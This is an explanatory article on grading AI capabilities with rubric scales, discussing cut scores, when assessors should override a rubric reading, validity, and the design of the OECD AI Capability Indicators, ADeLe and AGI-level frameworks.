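# Scoring AI capabilities with rubrics, and when experts should override the score

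## What a rubric reading is and what an override changes

Assessors use a rubric scale to grade an AI system by comparing evidence about its performance with written descriptions of levels. Schools have long graded essays and projects this way, and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, now publishes a set of similar scales for AI, each with five levels. Sometimes assessors follow the scale's rules to a level but report a different one, because they think the rules don't account for something about the system. Experts in educational and psychological testing have long debated whether assessors should do this, and most of the vocabulary comes from those fields.

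### The basic terms

Suppose a company wants to know how well an AI system does office work on a computer without help, such as moving appointments, changing travel bookings and filing expense claims. That ability is a construct, which *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) defines as a theoretical attribute, such as an AI capability, that a test is supposed to measure. Nobody can observe the ability directly, so the test matters only as a stand-in for it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics because that determines whether it can file taxes or price insurance. They are much less interested in its score on any one mathematics benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks).

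A rubric is a set of written rules for turning evidence into a score or level. ASCD's *What's Wrong and What's Right with Rubrics*, an article for teachers, lists three parts: criteria for judging the work, definitions of quality, and a strategy for scoring. The company's rubric is a simple one, with 100 office tasks that are each scored pass or fail, and a system that passes at least 80% reaches level 3.

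Each level has a level descriptor, a sentence or two on what a system at that level can do. Here level 2 reads "completes routine tasks when a person checks each step" and level 3 reads "completes routine tasks of several steps without help". School tests also use level descriptors. In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie reproduce the ones for fourth-grade reading from a national assessment in the United States. A pupil at the basic level makes simple inferences from a text, and a pupil at the proficient level also draws conclusions from it. The cutoff, or cut score, is the number that separates two levels, 80% in the company's case.

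A reading is the level the rubric gives when its rules are followed, before any expert changes it. The system passes 78 of the 100 tasks, which is below 80%, so its reading is level 2.

A rater, who can be a person or a second AI model, decides whether an expense claim counts as correctly filed. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) describes how testing organisations should prepare human raters for written and spoken exam answers. They should train raters on worked examples with notes, check that they qualify before they score anything, and then monitor them for consistency and, separately, for accuracy. If two raters mark the same expense claims and pass the same ones, inter-rater reliability is high. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the interpretation and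 use of a score, so the same score can be good evidence that a system can file expense claims and poor evidence that it can run a payroll.

### In what sense the reading is objective

A rubric reading is objective in a narrow sense. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish two ways of combining facts about a case. In the clinical way, a person weighs the facts in their head. In the mechanical way, a formal procedure produces the result, so anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer. Grove and Meehl were writing about predictions of human behaviour and health, but their definition fits the office test well. It includes even a rule that cuts a single variable at a fixed and perhaps arbitrary point, such as "at least 80%", which gives level 2 for 78 passes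 and 22 failures whoever applies it.

The definition allows the inputs to be matters of opinion. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It combined 30 ratings, which ranged from the duration of the illness to highly interpretive judgements of the patient's character. Its author had also assigned the weights by judgement, but the scale still combined the ratings mechanically. Any rubric that relies on human raters likewise applies a fixed rule to marks that somebody had to decide.

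People also made judgements before the system attempted any task. They chose office work as the construct, decided that "without help" was the mark of level 3, and picked the 80% cutoff, which critics have attacked hardest. In *Standards and Criteria*, the education researcher Glass (1976) recalled measurement experts who set the cutoff for mastery at two-thirds, 70% or 90% of items correct, apparently by temperament, without asking how hard the items would be. He gave the example of two items on a reading test for second-graders that tested the same narrow skill, recognising the letters "ir" in a printed word. 56% of pupils chose correctly when the word was "firm", and 88% did when it was "girl". A standard of eight correct out of ten is therefore much harder to meet on items like "firm". The office test has the same weakness. If it had included more calendar tasks and fewer expense claims,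 the same system might have passed 85.

Glass went on to call the whole process "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined". NCME's *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), a training text for measurement specialists, quotes this verdict alongside the reply of opponents who denied that standard setting was arbitrary. Zieky and Perie aim to help people set cutoffs, but they grant a good part of what Glass claimed. They write that "no purely objective methods exist" and that equally well-qualified groups of judges are likely to set different cut scores. They recommend choosing the judges with care, documenting every step, and checking after a round of testing whether the levels make sense.

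Even if 80% was only somebody's opinion, an assessor's opinion about one system is not an equal substitute for it. The office test's 80% cutoff was fixed before the system's results were seen, and it applies to every system tested. An assessor who moves one system up a level has already seen the result and makes the change for that system alone. If 80% is the wrong cutoff, the company can change it for every system. Zieky and Perie expect policymakers to make adjustments of that kind before a cutoff comes into use, for instance because they would rather pass marginal candidates than fail them. The assessor may still be right about the system, but the arbitrariness of the cutoff is not evidence of that.

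### Three routes to level 3 safeguards

As a safeguard, the company's rules require a person to approve every payment that a level 3 system makes. If someone reviews the 22 failed tasks, the review could end in three ways.

Five of the failed tasks might turn out to be impossible to pass, for example because they ask the system to open a file that does not exist. The company then corrects the score by removing those tasks and applying the same rule to the remaining 95. The system passed 78 of them, or 82%, which is level 3.

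Even when all the tasks are sound, an assessor may notice that many of the system's failures look like near misses. For example, the system may have changed the right booking but saved the receipt in the wrong folder. If the assessor concludes that the system is really at level 3 and reports that instead of the level the rubric gives, this is an override.

In a precautionary classification, the assessor instead accepts that the system has not shown level 3 ability and leaves the level at 2. But the assessor worries about what happens if the test has underrated the system, so the company requires a person to approve the payments anyway.

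| | Reading | Reported level | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 78/100, level 2 | 2 | Level 2 |
| Correction | 78/95, level 3 | 3 | Level 3 |
| Override | 78/100, level 2 | 3 | Level 3 |
| Precautionary classification | 78/100, level 2 | 2 | Level 3 |

An employee who sees only the new approval step cannot tell which of these happened. The company is making a different claim in each case, so it would have to show a sceptic different evidence.

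A correction is a claim about the test, so a reviewer can check it against the task files without holding any view on how capable the system is. Passes can be faulty as well as failures, and a reviewer who checks only the failures can only push the score up. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten benchmarks for agents (AI systems that act through software over several steps), which found that agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. If the reviewer of the office test also found ten undeserved passes, the score would be 68 of 85, exactly 80%, and an eleventh would put the system back at level 2.

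An assessor who overrides the score is claiming that the system has an ability that did not show up when the rule was correctly applied to sound tasks. The assessor needs evidence that systems with near misses of this kind tend to have level 3 ability, for example that they do as well in real offices as systems that pass 80% of the tasks. It would also matter whether the assessor had checked for lucky passes among the 78, and had inspected other systems just under the line as sympathetically.

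A score's closeness to the cutoff is little reason on its own to override it. Zieky and Perie warn that most tests cannot distinguish well between candidates whose scores are very close, and the office test has this limitation. A system that passes 80% of such tasks in the long run would score 78 or lower on roughly 35% of random sets of 100 tasks, and a system with a long-run rate of 76% would score 78 or higher about as often. Chance could just as easily have raised this system's score as lowered it.

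An override also removes what made the reading objective. In *Clinstix*, a set of lecture notes on psychological prediction, Vrieze (2016) observes that a mechanical procedure always gives the same outcome for the same data, then raises the case of someone who "tweaks" the output by clinical judgement. The tweaked result depends on who tweaked it. An assessor who believes that near misses deserve credit can instead write a partial-credit rule and rescore every system under it. That would be a new rubric with new readings, open to criticism as a rubric.

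A precautionary classification is a claim about consequences, so it does not require evidence that the system has reached level 3. The company has to show that the reading is uncertain and that underrating the system would do more harm than an unnecessary approval step. Zieky and Perie give the example of airline pilots, where licensing someone who deserves to fail is plainly worse than failing someone who deserves to pass. They add that in most school settings people disagree about which error is worse, and more testing will not settle the disagreement because it is over values. The same may be true of many safeguards, since two assessors can agree on every fact about the office system and still disagree about whether the approval step is worth the delay.

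Confusing the three causes problems later. Suppose the next version of the system passes 83 of the 100 tasks and reads as level 3. If the company classified the old version as a precaution, its records show a rise from level 2 to level 3. If someone entered that precaution as an override, the records show level 3 for both versions, with no sign of the improvement. A correction also affects other systems, because the five broken tasks must be removed for every system, past and future, to keep the scores comparable. Entering an override as a correction is probably the worst confusion, because readers will then mistake one assessor's opinion for the result of the rule.

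### Why agreement is not enough

A company unsure about an override might ask a second and third assessor. If all three say level 3, the judgement is reliable in the sense that it does not depend on which assessor made it, but they could still all be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose that in 30 of the office tasks the correct outcome is to leave the records alone, because the request breaks company policy. A program that does nothing passes all 30. Two raters compare the final records with the answer key and agree on every task, so their inter-rater reliability is perfect. Caban calls this kind of agreement "agreement on distortion", because it rests on a distorted signal. The raters measured only whether the records changed, but the test was meant to measure whether the system can recognise a forbidden request. The 30 passes are no evidence that it can.

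Reliability still matters. At 78%, if a different rater would have passed just two more tasks, the level depends on the rater. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, calls reliability necessary but insufficient, because a benchmark can reproduce the same score while leaving out much of what it should cover. Caban offers a rough model of how validity is lost. He treats an evaluation as a chain of task writing, user simulation and judging, and multiplies the fractions of validity that remain after each stage. If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25%, at most 42% of the valid signal is left (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75), and flawless judging would raise that only to 56%. Caban presents the formula as a conceptual bound that he does not claim to have proved, and the percentages here are illustrations, not measurements.

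There is some direct evidence that AI benchmarks do not measure the concepts they are meant to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined whether 56 benchmarks rank AI models similarly when they test the same named concept (convergent validity) and differently when they test different concepts (discriminant validity). Rankings on benchmarks for different concepts, such as knowledge and reasoning, correlated as strongly as rankings on benchmarks for the same concept. This could be because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. In some cases, however, sharing a design feature, such as the score format, was associated with a stronger correlation than sharing a concept. That result is harder to explain by general ability, and it suggests that benchmark scores partly reflect the design of the benchmark.

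Weak validity is the best reason for overrides. An experienced assessor may see that 100 office tasks leave out half of office work, which an 80% threshold cannot detect. But the same assessor, and a panel of colleagues, may also be swayed by something irrelevant, such as how fluently the system explained its failures. Determining whether the assessor is right or has been swayed requires evidence from outside the panel, such as how the system later performs in a real office. Assessors therefore need to decide when, and on what evidence, the level they report should differ from the reading.

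## How capability scales are built

An assessor who disagrees with a score often disagrees with a choice that the scale's makers made before anyone tested the system. The makers choose which ability to measure, how many levels to use, how to describe each level, which examples to attach, which group of people to use as the comparison, and where the scale should end. The OECD and a team of academics have each published a set of scales for AI, and they made most of these choices differently.

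### From the construct to the top level

The makers of a scale first decide how broad a capability it should measure. The company with the office test could grade how well an AI files expense claims, does office work in general, or solves problems of any kind. Labour economists who study automation usually work with tasks. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025) gives two reasons for grading broad capabilities instead. A modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of tasks, more than a policymaker can follow, and a single task usually draws on several skills that a new AI technique may affect differently. The drawback is that a single level must then summarize many kinds of performance.

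More levels let a scale register smaller improvements, if raters can tell neighbouring levels apart. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a set of scales for rating how demanding AI test questions are. They stopped at 5 because they think people and language models both struggle to make finer distinctions with a single rubric. The OECD uses five levels, mainly so that readers outside the field can understand the scale, but a system can improve considerably without reaching the next level.

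Descriptors have to separate each level from the next. Between levels 2 and 3 of the office test, the tasks get longer and the system is no longer supervised. A system that finishes one-step tasks alone but fails at longer ones fits neither descriptor. A bundled descriptor combines abilities that a system can have separately, so raters have to decide which ability counts.

Anchors are examples attached to a scale's levels to make the descriptors more concrete. The word "routine" is vague until the company attaches an example, such as moving one appointment in one calendar. Zhou and colleagues attach three anchors to every level and report that these helped both the people who read the rubrics and the language model that applied them. Anchors can also mislead, since a rater may match a task to an example that is only superficially similar and skip the descriptor.

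Many descriptors compare the system with people, so the makers have to say which people. The company's answer would depend on whether it compared its system with a temp in their first week or an experienced accountant. The OECD acknowledges that some of its scales use average human performance and others expert performance. It plans either to make the baselines consistent or to vary them on purpose.

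A scale's designers can end it at human performance or at the hardest test available, or they can leave it open-ended. If they end it, every system beyond the last level gets the same score, and the scale stops recording progress. Testing specialists call this a ceiling effect.

### What arithmetic a level allows

The type of scale determines whether it is valid to average levels, which people are tempted to do because levels look like numbers. The psychologist S. S. Stevens published the usual classification of scales in 1946, and three of his types matter here.

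| Type | What the numbers carry | What one may do with them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Rank, take a median | Finishing places in a race |
| Interval | Order and equal steps | Also subtract and average | Degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, equal steps and a true zero | Also say "twice as much" | Metres, seconds, kelvins |

Most rubric levels are ordinal. Level 3 is above level 2, but nobody has shown that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 3 to 4. Suppose system A is at level 3 in both language and vision, while system B is at level 4 in language and level 1 in vision. A has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But the numbers on an ordinal scale show only order, so level 4 could be renamed "level 8" without changing what any level means. That would raise B's average to 4.5 and put B ahead.

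An interval scale removes that problem, but its zero is still arbitrary. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Only a ratio scale supports claims that one thing is twice another. The office test's 78 passes are on a ratio scale as a count of tasks but not as a measure of ability, because the tasks that separate a system with 80 passes from one with 40 may be much harder than the first 40.

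### The OECD indicators

The OECD released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The work took five years and, by the OECD's count, involved more than 50 experts. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped develop the scales, and 25 researchers from AI, psychology and education reviewed them in late 2024. Some reviewers judged whether the whole framework covered enough, and others examined the scales in their own field. Such a review can catch unclear descriptors and missing abilities, but it cannot establish whether systems at level 3 do better at real work than systems at level 2.

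The nine scales cover language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation; and robotic intelligence. The OECD also drafted a scale for consciousness, which it describes in a technical report but left out of the release.

Level 1 on each scale is for problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving web pages, as Google Search does. Level 5 is for systems that reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The OECD wants the levels in between to differ in kind and not just in score. On the manipulation scale, for example, a level 2 robot handles objects of various shapes in a controlled space without much clutter. A level 3 robot copes with changing surroundings and with objects that vary in size and weight.

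Ideally, every scale would be based on formal tests that give comparable results for people and machines. The middle levels often have standard benchmarks, but many of the higher levels have no adequate test, so experts estimated where AI stood. The evidence is therefore weakest for the levels that systems will reach next.

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the best systems of November 2024 at level 3 in four domains (language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory) and at level 2 in the other five. The OECD notes that this clustering is an indirect consequence of how it built the scales. Each scale lays out the main steps in its field, from the past to a hypothetical future of full human equivalence. The lower levels describe what AI had already achieved and the upper levels describe what remained, so the best systems of the day were almost bound to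 land near the middle. If the OECD had built the scales in 2015, the language abilities of 2024 would presumably have been rated higher.

A score of level 3 in both vision and creativity therefore does not show that the two fields have progressed equally. Each level's descriptor is more informative than its number.

The scales are also inconsistent about hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as facts. On the knowledge scale, systems stop hallucinating only at level 5. Critical thinking also appears at level 5 on the language scale, but the critical evaluation of knowledge appears at level 3 on the metacognition scale. The OECD attributes this to different views about how hard the problem is, and acknowledges that it may need to harmonise the scales. For now, if a developer taught models to check their own claims reliably, the advance would count towards level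 3 on the metacognition scale but towards level 5, full human equivalence, on the other two.

The ratings are also getting old. The experts considered an early preview of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, and the OECD left AI agents released in 2025 to the next edition. It planned the first update for early 2026. In June 2026 the web page for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project listed new publications but no new ratings, and there is no sign of an update since.

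*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026), from the same project, uses the scales to compare AI capabilities with the requirements of occupations in all nine domains. It expresses the difference as a "gap" index, in which a small gap means that AI is close to what the occupation needs. If the index adds up differences between levels, it treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and a step in vision as equal to a step in social interaction. The published levels are ordered by difficulty, but order alone does not justify either assumption. If the index also relies on the November 2024 ratings, its gaps describe systems that are now almost two years old.

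### ADeLe

Unlike the OECD's scales, which grade AI systems, ADeLe grades tasks. Zhou and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2025, and AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI* cites the version that *Nature* published in 2026. Each of ADeLe's 18 rubrics gives a task a level from 0 to 5+ for one kind of demand. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal expression, and five cover knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday customs. The last two, volume and atypicality, cover what makes a task harder without requiring more skill. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need, and atypicality is how unlikely it is that the task has already appeared online or in a textbook.

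The team had a language model apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A system's ability on a dimension is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, so abilities and demands share one scale.

In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues trace the ability rubrics to research on human mental tests, animal cognition and AI. They wanted concepts that people already understand, and concede that all such taxonomies are "culture-laden". They could in principle have built a taxonomy from machine behaviour alone, but judged the population of machines too arbitrary and changeable for that.

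Here is a paraphrase of one of the rubrics, with one of the three anchors for each level. It covers mind modelling and social cognition, the ability to work out what other people think, want and feel.

| Level | What the task requires | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No attention to other minds | Solving a Sudoku alone |
| 1 | Noticing or copying others, without working out what they think | Pressing a vending machine's buttons in the order someone else did |
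| 2 | A basic sense of why people act as they do | Seeing that someone who wrinkles their nose at sour milk dislikes the smell |
| 3 | Attributing a particular belief, wish or feeling to someone | Telling a colleague about a friend's new job because they have not heard |
| 4 | Reasoning explicitly about another person's mind, and keeping it apart from one's own | Predicting that Sally will search the basket for her marble, since she did not see Anne put it in a box |
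| 5+ | Combining the beliefs, aims and feelings of several people | Leading a negotiation in which each side has its own beliefs about the others' intentions |

Suppose the office test includes this question: "Ana flew out this morning for a meeting at the client's Lisbon office. While she was in the air the client moved the meeting to Porto, and she has not read her messages. Where will she go when she lands?" A system that uses only its own knowledge will answer Porto. To answer Lisbon, it has to separate what it knows from what Ana knows and predict how she will act on a false belief. That goes beyond level 3, which requires only noticing that Ana has not heard the news. It is not level 5+, because only one person's beliefs matter. The question has the same structure as the Sally's marble question, and a rater should give it level 4.

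Small changes to a question's wording change its level. If the system only has to realise that Ana needs to hear about the change, the closest anchor is the example of the friend's new job, at level 3. The same question gets level 0 on the quantitative reasoning rubric because it involves no quantities. Scoring each demand separately is the main attraction of the method, because when a system fails a question, the developer can see which demands the question made.

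#### How far apart the levels are

Zhou and colleagues spaced the levels by starting with the knowledge rubrics, whose levels run roughly from elementary school to graduate education. They used statistics on how many people reach each stage, along with how specialised subjects become, to estimate that about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can answer a question of level *l*. That is one in 10 for level 2, one in 100 for level 3 and one in 10,000 for level 5. They applied this rule of thumb to every rubric so that level 3 in logic would be about as demanding as level 3 in chemistry.

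They also state the rule in terms of samples. A task belongs to level *l* if at least 95% of groups of 10^*l* people would include someone who gets it right. They define the level as the "highest" number for which this holds, but the rule only works with the lowest, because a larger group is always more likely to include a success. A task is then at level 2 if between about 3% and 26% of people can do it, and at level 4 if between about 0.03% and 0.3% can.

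The question about Ana shows how far a rubric can depart from the population rule. Psychologists use the problem of Sally's marble to test young children, and most children solve it by about age five. Nearly all adults would too, so the problem belongs at level 0 or 1 by the population rule, although it is an anchor for level 4. The rubric sensibly orders tasks by how complicated the reasoning about minds is. But level 4 in mind modelling is then far less rare than level 4 in chemistry, which makes comparisons between a system's levels on the two rubrics much less meaningful.

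#### Is it a ratio scale?

Zhou and colleagues argue that their scales are ratio scales. They say the scales have a true zero because a task can demand none of an ability (naming the capital of Japan takes no arithmetic). They also want to be able to say that a task at level 6 demands twice as much as a task at level 3. Raters assign only whole levels, but Zhou and colleagues note that researchers commonly treat ordinal scales with five or more levels as interval or ratio scales.

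The case for the zero is convincing, but the case that twice the level means twice the amount is not. If each level is ten times rarer than the one below, the levels behave like earthquake magnitudes, and a magnitude 8 earthquake is far more than twice as strong as a magnitude 4. The volume rubric uses a logarithm of time, so the ratio between two levels depends on the unit of time. The base-10 logarithm of 100 minutes is 2 and that of 10 minutes is 1, so the longer task seems to have twice the volume. Measured in seconds, the same tasks come to about 3.8 and 2.8, a ratio of about 1.4.

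The paper also interprets doubling through the log odds of success, the logarithm of the ratio of a system's chance of passing to its chance of failing. According to the paper, the log odds halve when the level doubles. The logistic curves fitted to the results do not generally behave this way, because their log odds fall by the same amount with each added level. For example, if a system's log odds are 3 at level 1 and fall by 1 per level, they are 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 4, so the first doubling reduces them by a third and the second reduces them to zero.

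The claim that a scale's steps are equal is easier to defend than claims about ratios, at least on rubrics whose anchors follow the rule of ten. On those rubrics, it is reasonable to average levels or compare the size of two improvements, but not yet to say that one system has twice the ability of another.

### Two scales for general intelligence

Two other proposals grade progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches the full range of human mental abilities. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) defines most of its levels by percentiles of skilled adults. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms all humans. The OECD criticises this last definition as abstract and difficult to measure in practice. The criticism is fair, since the paper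 does not supply a set of tests. However, its percentiles specify a comparison group, which the OECD's own scales do not do consistently.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult in ten domains based on a leading theory of human intelligence. Each domain contributes up to 10% of the total score, so a point for mathematics counts as much as a point for memory. This equal weighting is a choice, and different weights could change which of two systems scores higher.

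### Bundled descriptors

Someone who knows only that a system is at level 2 on the OECD's social interaction scale cannot tell which abilities it has, because the level bundles several together. Its descriptor covers simple movements that express emotion, memory of past encounters, and the detection of feelings from tone and context. The OECD's experts put both GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT, and Sony's robot AIBO at this level. GPT-4o has a strong social memory but no body and no sense of identity, while AIBO has a body and basic perception but is far worse at solving problems.

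The OECD has published two different rules for partial matches. According to its chapter on method, AI at a given level can simulate all aspects of the capability up to that level, but according to its overview of the ratings, a system needs only most of them. The second rule is more lenient and allowed language models to reach level 3 for language despite their hallucinations. It also means that a system can be rated at a level while lacking the one thing a particular user needs.

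ADeLe avoids some of this because every task gets 18 separate levels. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise that combines ten simple additions and earns credit only if all ten are right. It is harder than a single addition, but the extra difficulty is scored under volume, and the level for quantitative reasoning stays the same. Some bundling remains inside individual rubrics. On the rubric for identifying relevant information, a task can reach level 4 because it contains a lot of conflicting information, or because something crucial is missing and the system has to work out what. A system might be good at ignoring distractions and poor at noticing gaps, and a single ability figure would not show the difference.

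*Levels of AGI* combines more into one score than either, since its single grade for a general system covers a wide range of mental tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues do better by reporting their ten domains separately, but their total has the same weakness. A system could score 50% by getting middling results in every domain, or by getting full marks in five and zero in the other five.

### Ceilings

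The OECD's scales stop at level 5, which represents human equivalence. None of its ratings for 2024 was near the top, so the scales had room to record progress. But a system that matches people in every aspect of vision and one that goes well beyond them would currently both be rated level 5. The OECD distinguishes systems that do human things faster or more accurately from systems that do things no human can do, and says that future versions of the scales may cover the second kind.

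ADeLe's scales have no upper limit in principle, but the first version of its question set stops at level 5. Zhou and colleagues instructed the model that graded the questions to choose a whole number from 0 to 5, so version 1.0 has no questions above level 5, and the label "5+" covers everything harder. If a system passes more than half of the level 5 questions, its ability is above 5 and can only be estimated by extending a curve beyond the levels tested. In the 2025 paper, Llama-3.1-405B, an openly available model from Meta, was already close to that limit, with an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. The set also has few high-level questions for mind modelling, verbal expression and spatial reasoning, so the estimates there rest on less evidence.

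This kind of ceiling is fairly easy to raise. According to the paper, questions of level 7 or 8 could be added without much effect on the figures for older systems, which would fail them. The spacing rule is harder to extend. One person in a million should be able to answer a level 7 question, and no ordinary sample would include such a person. At level 11 it is one in ten billion, which is more people than are alive, so beyond that point the levels would need a definition that does not depend on how many people succeed.

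*Levels of AGI* gives the same top grade to every system that outperforms all humans. *A Definition of AGI* has a lower ceiling, because full marks require only the proficiency of a well-educated adult. A lower ceiling suits a definition, which has to mark a threshold, but it makes the score a poor record of progress once systems exceed that proficiency in some domains.

### Human norms

One good reason to measure AI against people is that human abilities change very slowly, so, as the OECD observes, levels that refer to them should keep their meaning as benchmarks are replaced. But the tasks that are hard for people often differ from those that are hard for AI. At the OECD's lowest levels, AI is frequently faster and more accurate than people, yet systems fluent in dozens of languages still hallucinate, for example by inventing sources. Overcoming hallucination does not correspond to any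 stage of human development, which may be part of the reason the OECD's experts placed the problem at different levels.

Zhou and colleagues dropped some human concepts on these grounds, including working memory and processing speed, which they consider important for describing people but not very informative about AI. Hendrycks and colleagues stay closer to the human theory and include both in their ten domains. Percentiles can mislead in a related way, because an employer who reads "expert" is likely to expect the usual human pattern of strengths, but a system at the 90th percentile of skilled adults may make mistakes that no skilled adult would make.

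Designers of human tests rarely need a rubric like Atypicality, which ADeLe uses to record how likely it is that a model saw each question during training. A person who correctly answers an obscure chemistry question has usually learned some chemistry, but a language model may have seen that exact question in training, and its correct answer is then weak evidence of how it would handle a new one. The office test has no such rubric, so an assessor who suspects that the system had already seen some of the 100 tasks would have to correct the test or override the score.

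## How evidence is turned into a level

An assessor turns raw results into a level in five steps. For the office test, the company first selects the evidence, which is one unaided attempt at each of 100 tasks. Raters then score each task as a pass or a fail. Next, the company combines the scores into one result using an aggregation rule, which here means adding up the passes. It compares the total of 78 with its cutoff of 80. Finally, it should report how far chance could have moved the total.

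The choice of evidence can determine the level before scoring begins. The OECD rates AI at level 3 for creativity because the rating describes the best systems of any type, and systems like AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google, found surprising strategies. The OECD's experts put language models at level 2 on the same scale, so the published rating would have been 2 if they had considered only language models.

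### Five aggregation rules

Suppose the office test has 100 tasks, 20 of each of five kinds. The system passes all 20 tasks on appointments, 19 on travel bookings, 18 on customer records, 13 on email replies and 8 on expense claims, for a total of 78. The company could turn these results into a level in several ways.

| Rule | How it works | Level for the office system |
|---|---|---|
| Every aspect met | The system must reach the standard on every part of the descriptor | Level 2: it passes 80% of tasks in only three of the five kinds |
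| Most aspects met | It must reach the standard on more than half of the parts | Level 3: three of five is enough |
| Weighted points | Each part earns points, and the more important parts earn more | Depends on the weights |
| Success above a cutoff | Each task is a success or a failure, and the share of successes decides the level | Level 2: 78% is below 80% |
| Position on a fitted curve | Assessors sort the tasks by difficulty and find where success falls to a set probability | Unknown until someone rates the difficulty of the tasks |

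With weighted points, the company might weight each kind of work by the hours its staff spend on it. If appointments and travel count for 30% each, records for 20%, and email and expense claims for 10% each, the system scores 87% and is at level 3. If the company cares more about money at risk, it might give expense claims 40% and the other four kinds 15% each. The same system then scores 68.5% and is at level 2.

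The rules differ mainly in whether a strength can make up for a weakness. Weighted points always allow this, at a rate the weights determine, while a rule that requires every aspect to be met never does. The "most aspects" rule is oddly lenient, because the system could fail all 20 expense claims and still be at level 3.

An "every aspect" rule also gets harder to satisfy as the rubric's designers split the descriptor into more parts. If a system passes each check 90% of the time and the checks are independent, it will pass all of them 66% of the time when there are four, but only 21% of the time when there are fifteen.

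In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) applied several scoring rules to the same results. They gave 70 management consulting tasks to three AI research agents, from OpenAI (o3), Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6) and Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each response went through about 15 pass-or-fail checks, and a former consultant scored it from 0 to 3 on five criteria, such as accurate data and sound reasoning. The basic score weights the checks and the consultant's average equally. A strict version gives a response zero overall if the consultant gave it a zero on any criterion. A response is acceptable if it has no zeros, averages at least 2.5 and passes at least 80% of the checks.

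| | o3 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic score (0–100) | 61.5 | 50.2 | 57.2 |
| Strict score (0–100) | 61.4 | 38.5 | 52.6 |
| Acceptable responses | 15.7% | 12.9% | 12.9% |

The strict rule doubles the gap between o3 and Claude, from 11 points to 23. Claude had 29 responses with at least one zero, and the rule removed the points they had earned on other criteria. Only seven o3 responses had a zero, and all seven scored zero on all five criteria, so they had almost no points to lose. The acceptance rule nearly closes the gap, with 11 acceptable responses for o3 and nine for each of the others. Gemini passed every check most often, on 14.3% of tasks, so an "every aspect" rule applied to the checks alone would have ranked it first.

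### The OECD's rating for language

The OECD has two rules for rating a system that only partly matches a level, and they give different levels for language models. Its chapter on method requires the system to meet all aspects of the level, while its overview of the ratings requires most of them. The experts placed language models at the threshold between levels 2 and 3 for language and rated them 3. The table compares the OECD's short version of the level 3 descriptor with the experts' comments on the models of late 2024.

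| What level 3 requires | What the experts found |
|---|---|
| Reliably understanding and producing meaning, with knowledge from many bodies of text | Excellent access to world knowledge, but a tendency to hallucinate |
| Advanced logical and social reasoning | No well-formed analytical reasoning |
| Handling text, speech and images | No weakness mentioned |
| Supporting a diverse range of languages | A strength |
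| Adapting through iterative learning | A strength when developers retrain the model, but no dynamic learning |

If every aspect must be met, the models are at level 2, because their reasoning falls short. They are probably at level 3 if meeting most aspects is enough. They clearly handle several media and many languages, and if retraining by a developer counts as adapting, they meet three of the five aspects.

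This count depends on how the descriptor is interpreted, and the OECD did not publish its own count. Someone who takes adapting to mean learning during use would count two out of five, which gives level 2. Splitting "logical and social reasoning" into two aspects would also change the total. The OECD lists the lack of dynamic learning among the models' limitations, although the short descriptor requires only iterative learning.

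The experts' rating of 3 was an override if the scale follows the "all aspects" rule, which gives a 2, but not if it follows the "most aspects" rule, which gives a 3. The "most aspects" rule fits better, since the OECD justifies the rating by saying that the models meet most of the other aspects. I would not call the rating an override, but the rule is so vague that the experts could have defended either level.

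The chapter on method also says that any single system may lack some aspects, because the scales describe the general state of the art. That would reconcile the two rules if different systems together covered all the aspects. It does not reconcile them for language, because that rating is based on language models, which the OECD describes as sharing the same weaknesses.

Hallucination counted for more in problem solving. The OECD's experts found that language models met some level 3 requirements, such as solving problems described in ordinary words, but judged them too brittle because of hallucinations and kept the rating at 2. For vision, they knew of a few systems with limited level 4 abilities but did not consider them reliable enough, so they kept that rating at 3. All three decisions are compatible with the "most aspects" rule, since meeting some requirements is less than meeting most.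 But the OECD does not specify how unreliable a system can be and still qualify for a level. Its summary table also rates both language and vision at 3, although language models barely reached that level and some vision systems were starting to exceed it.

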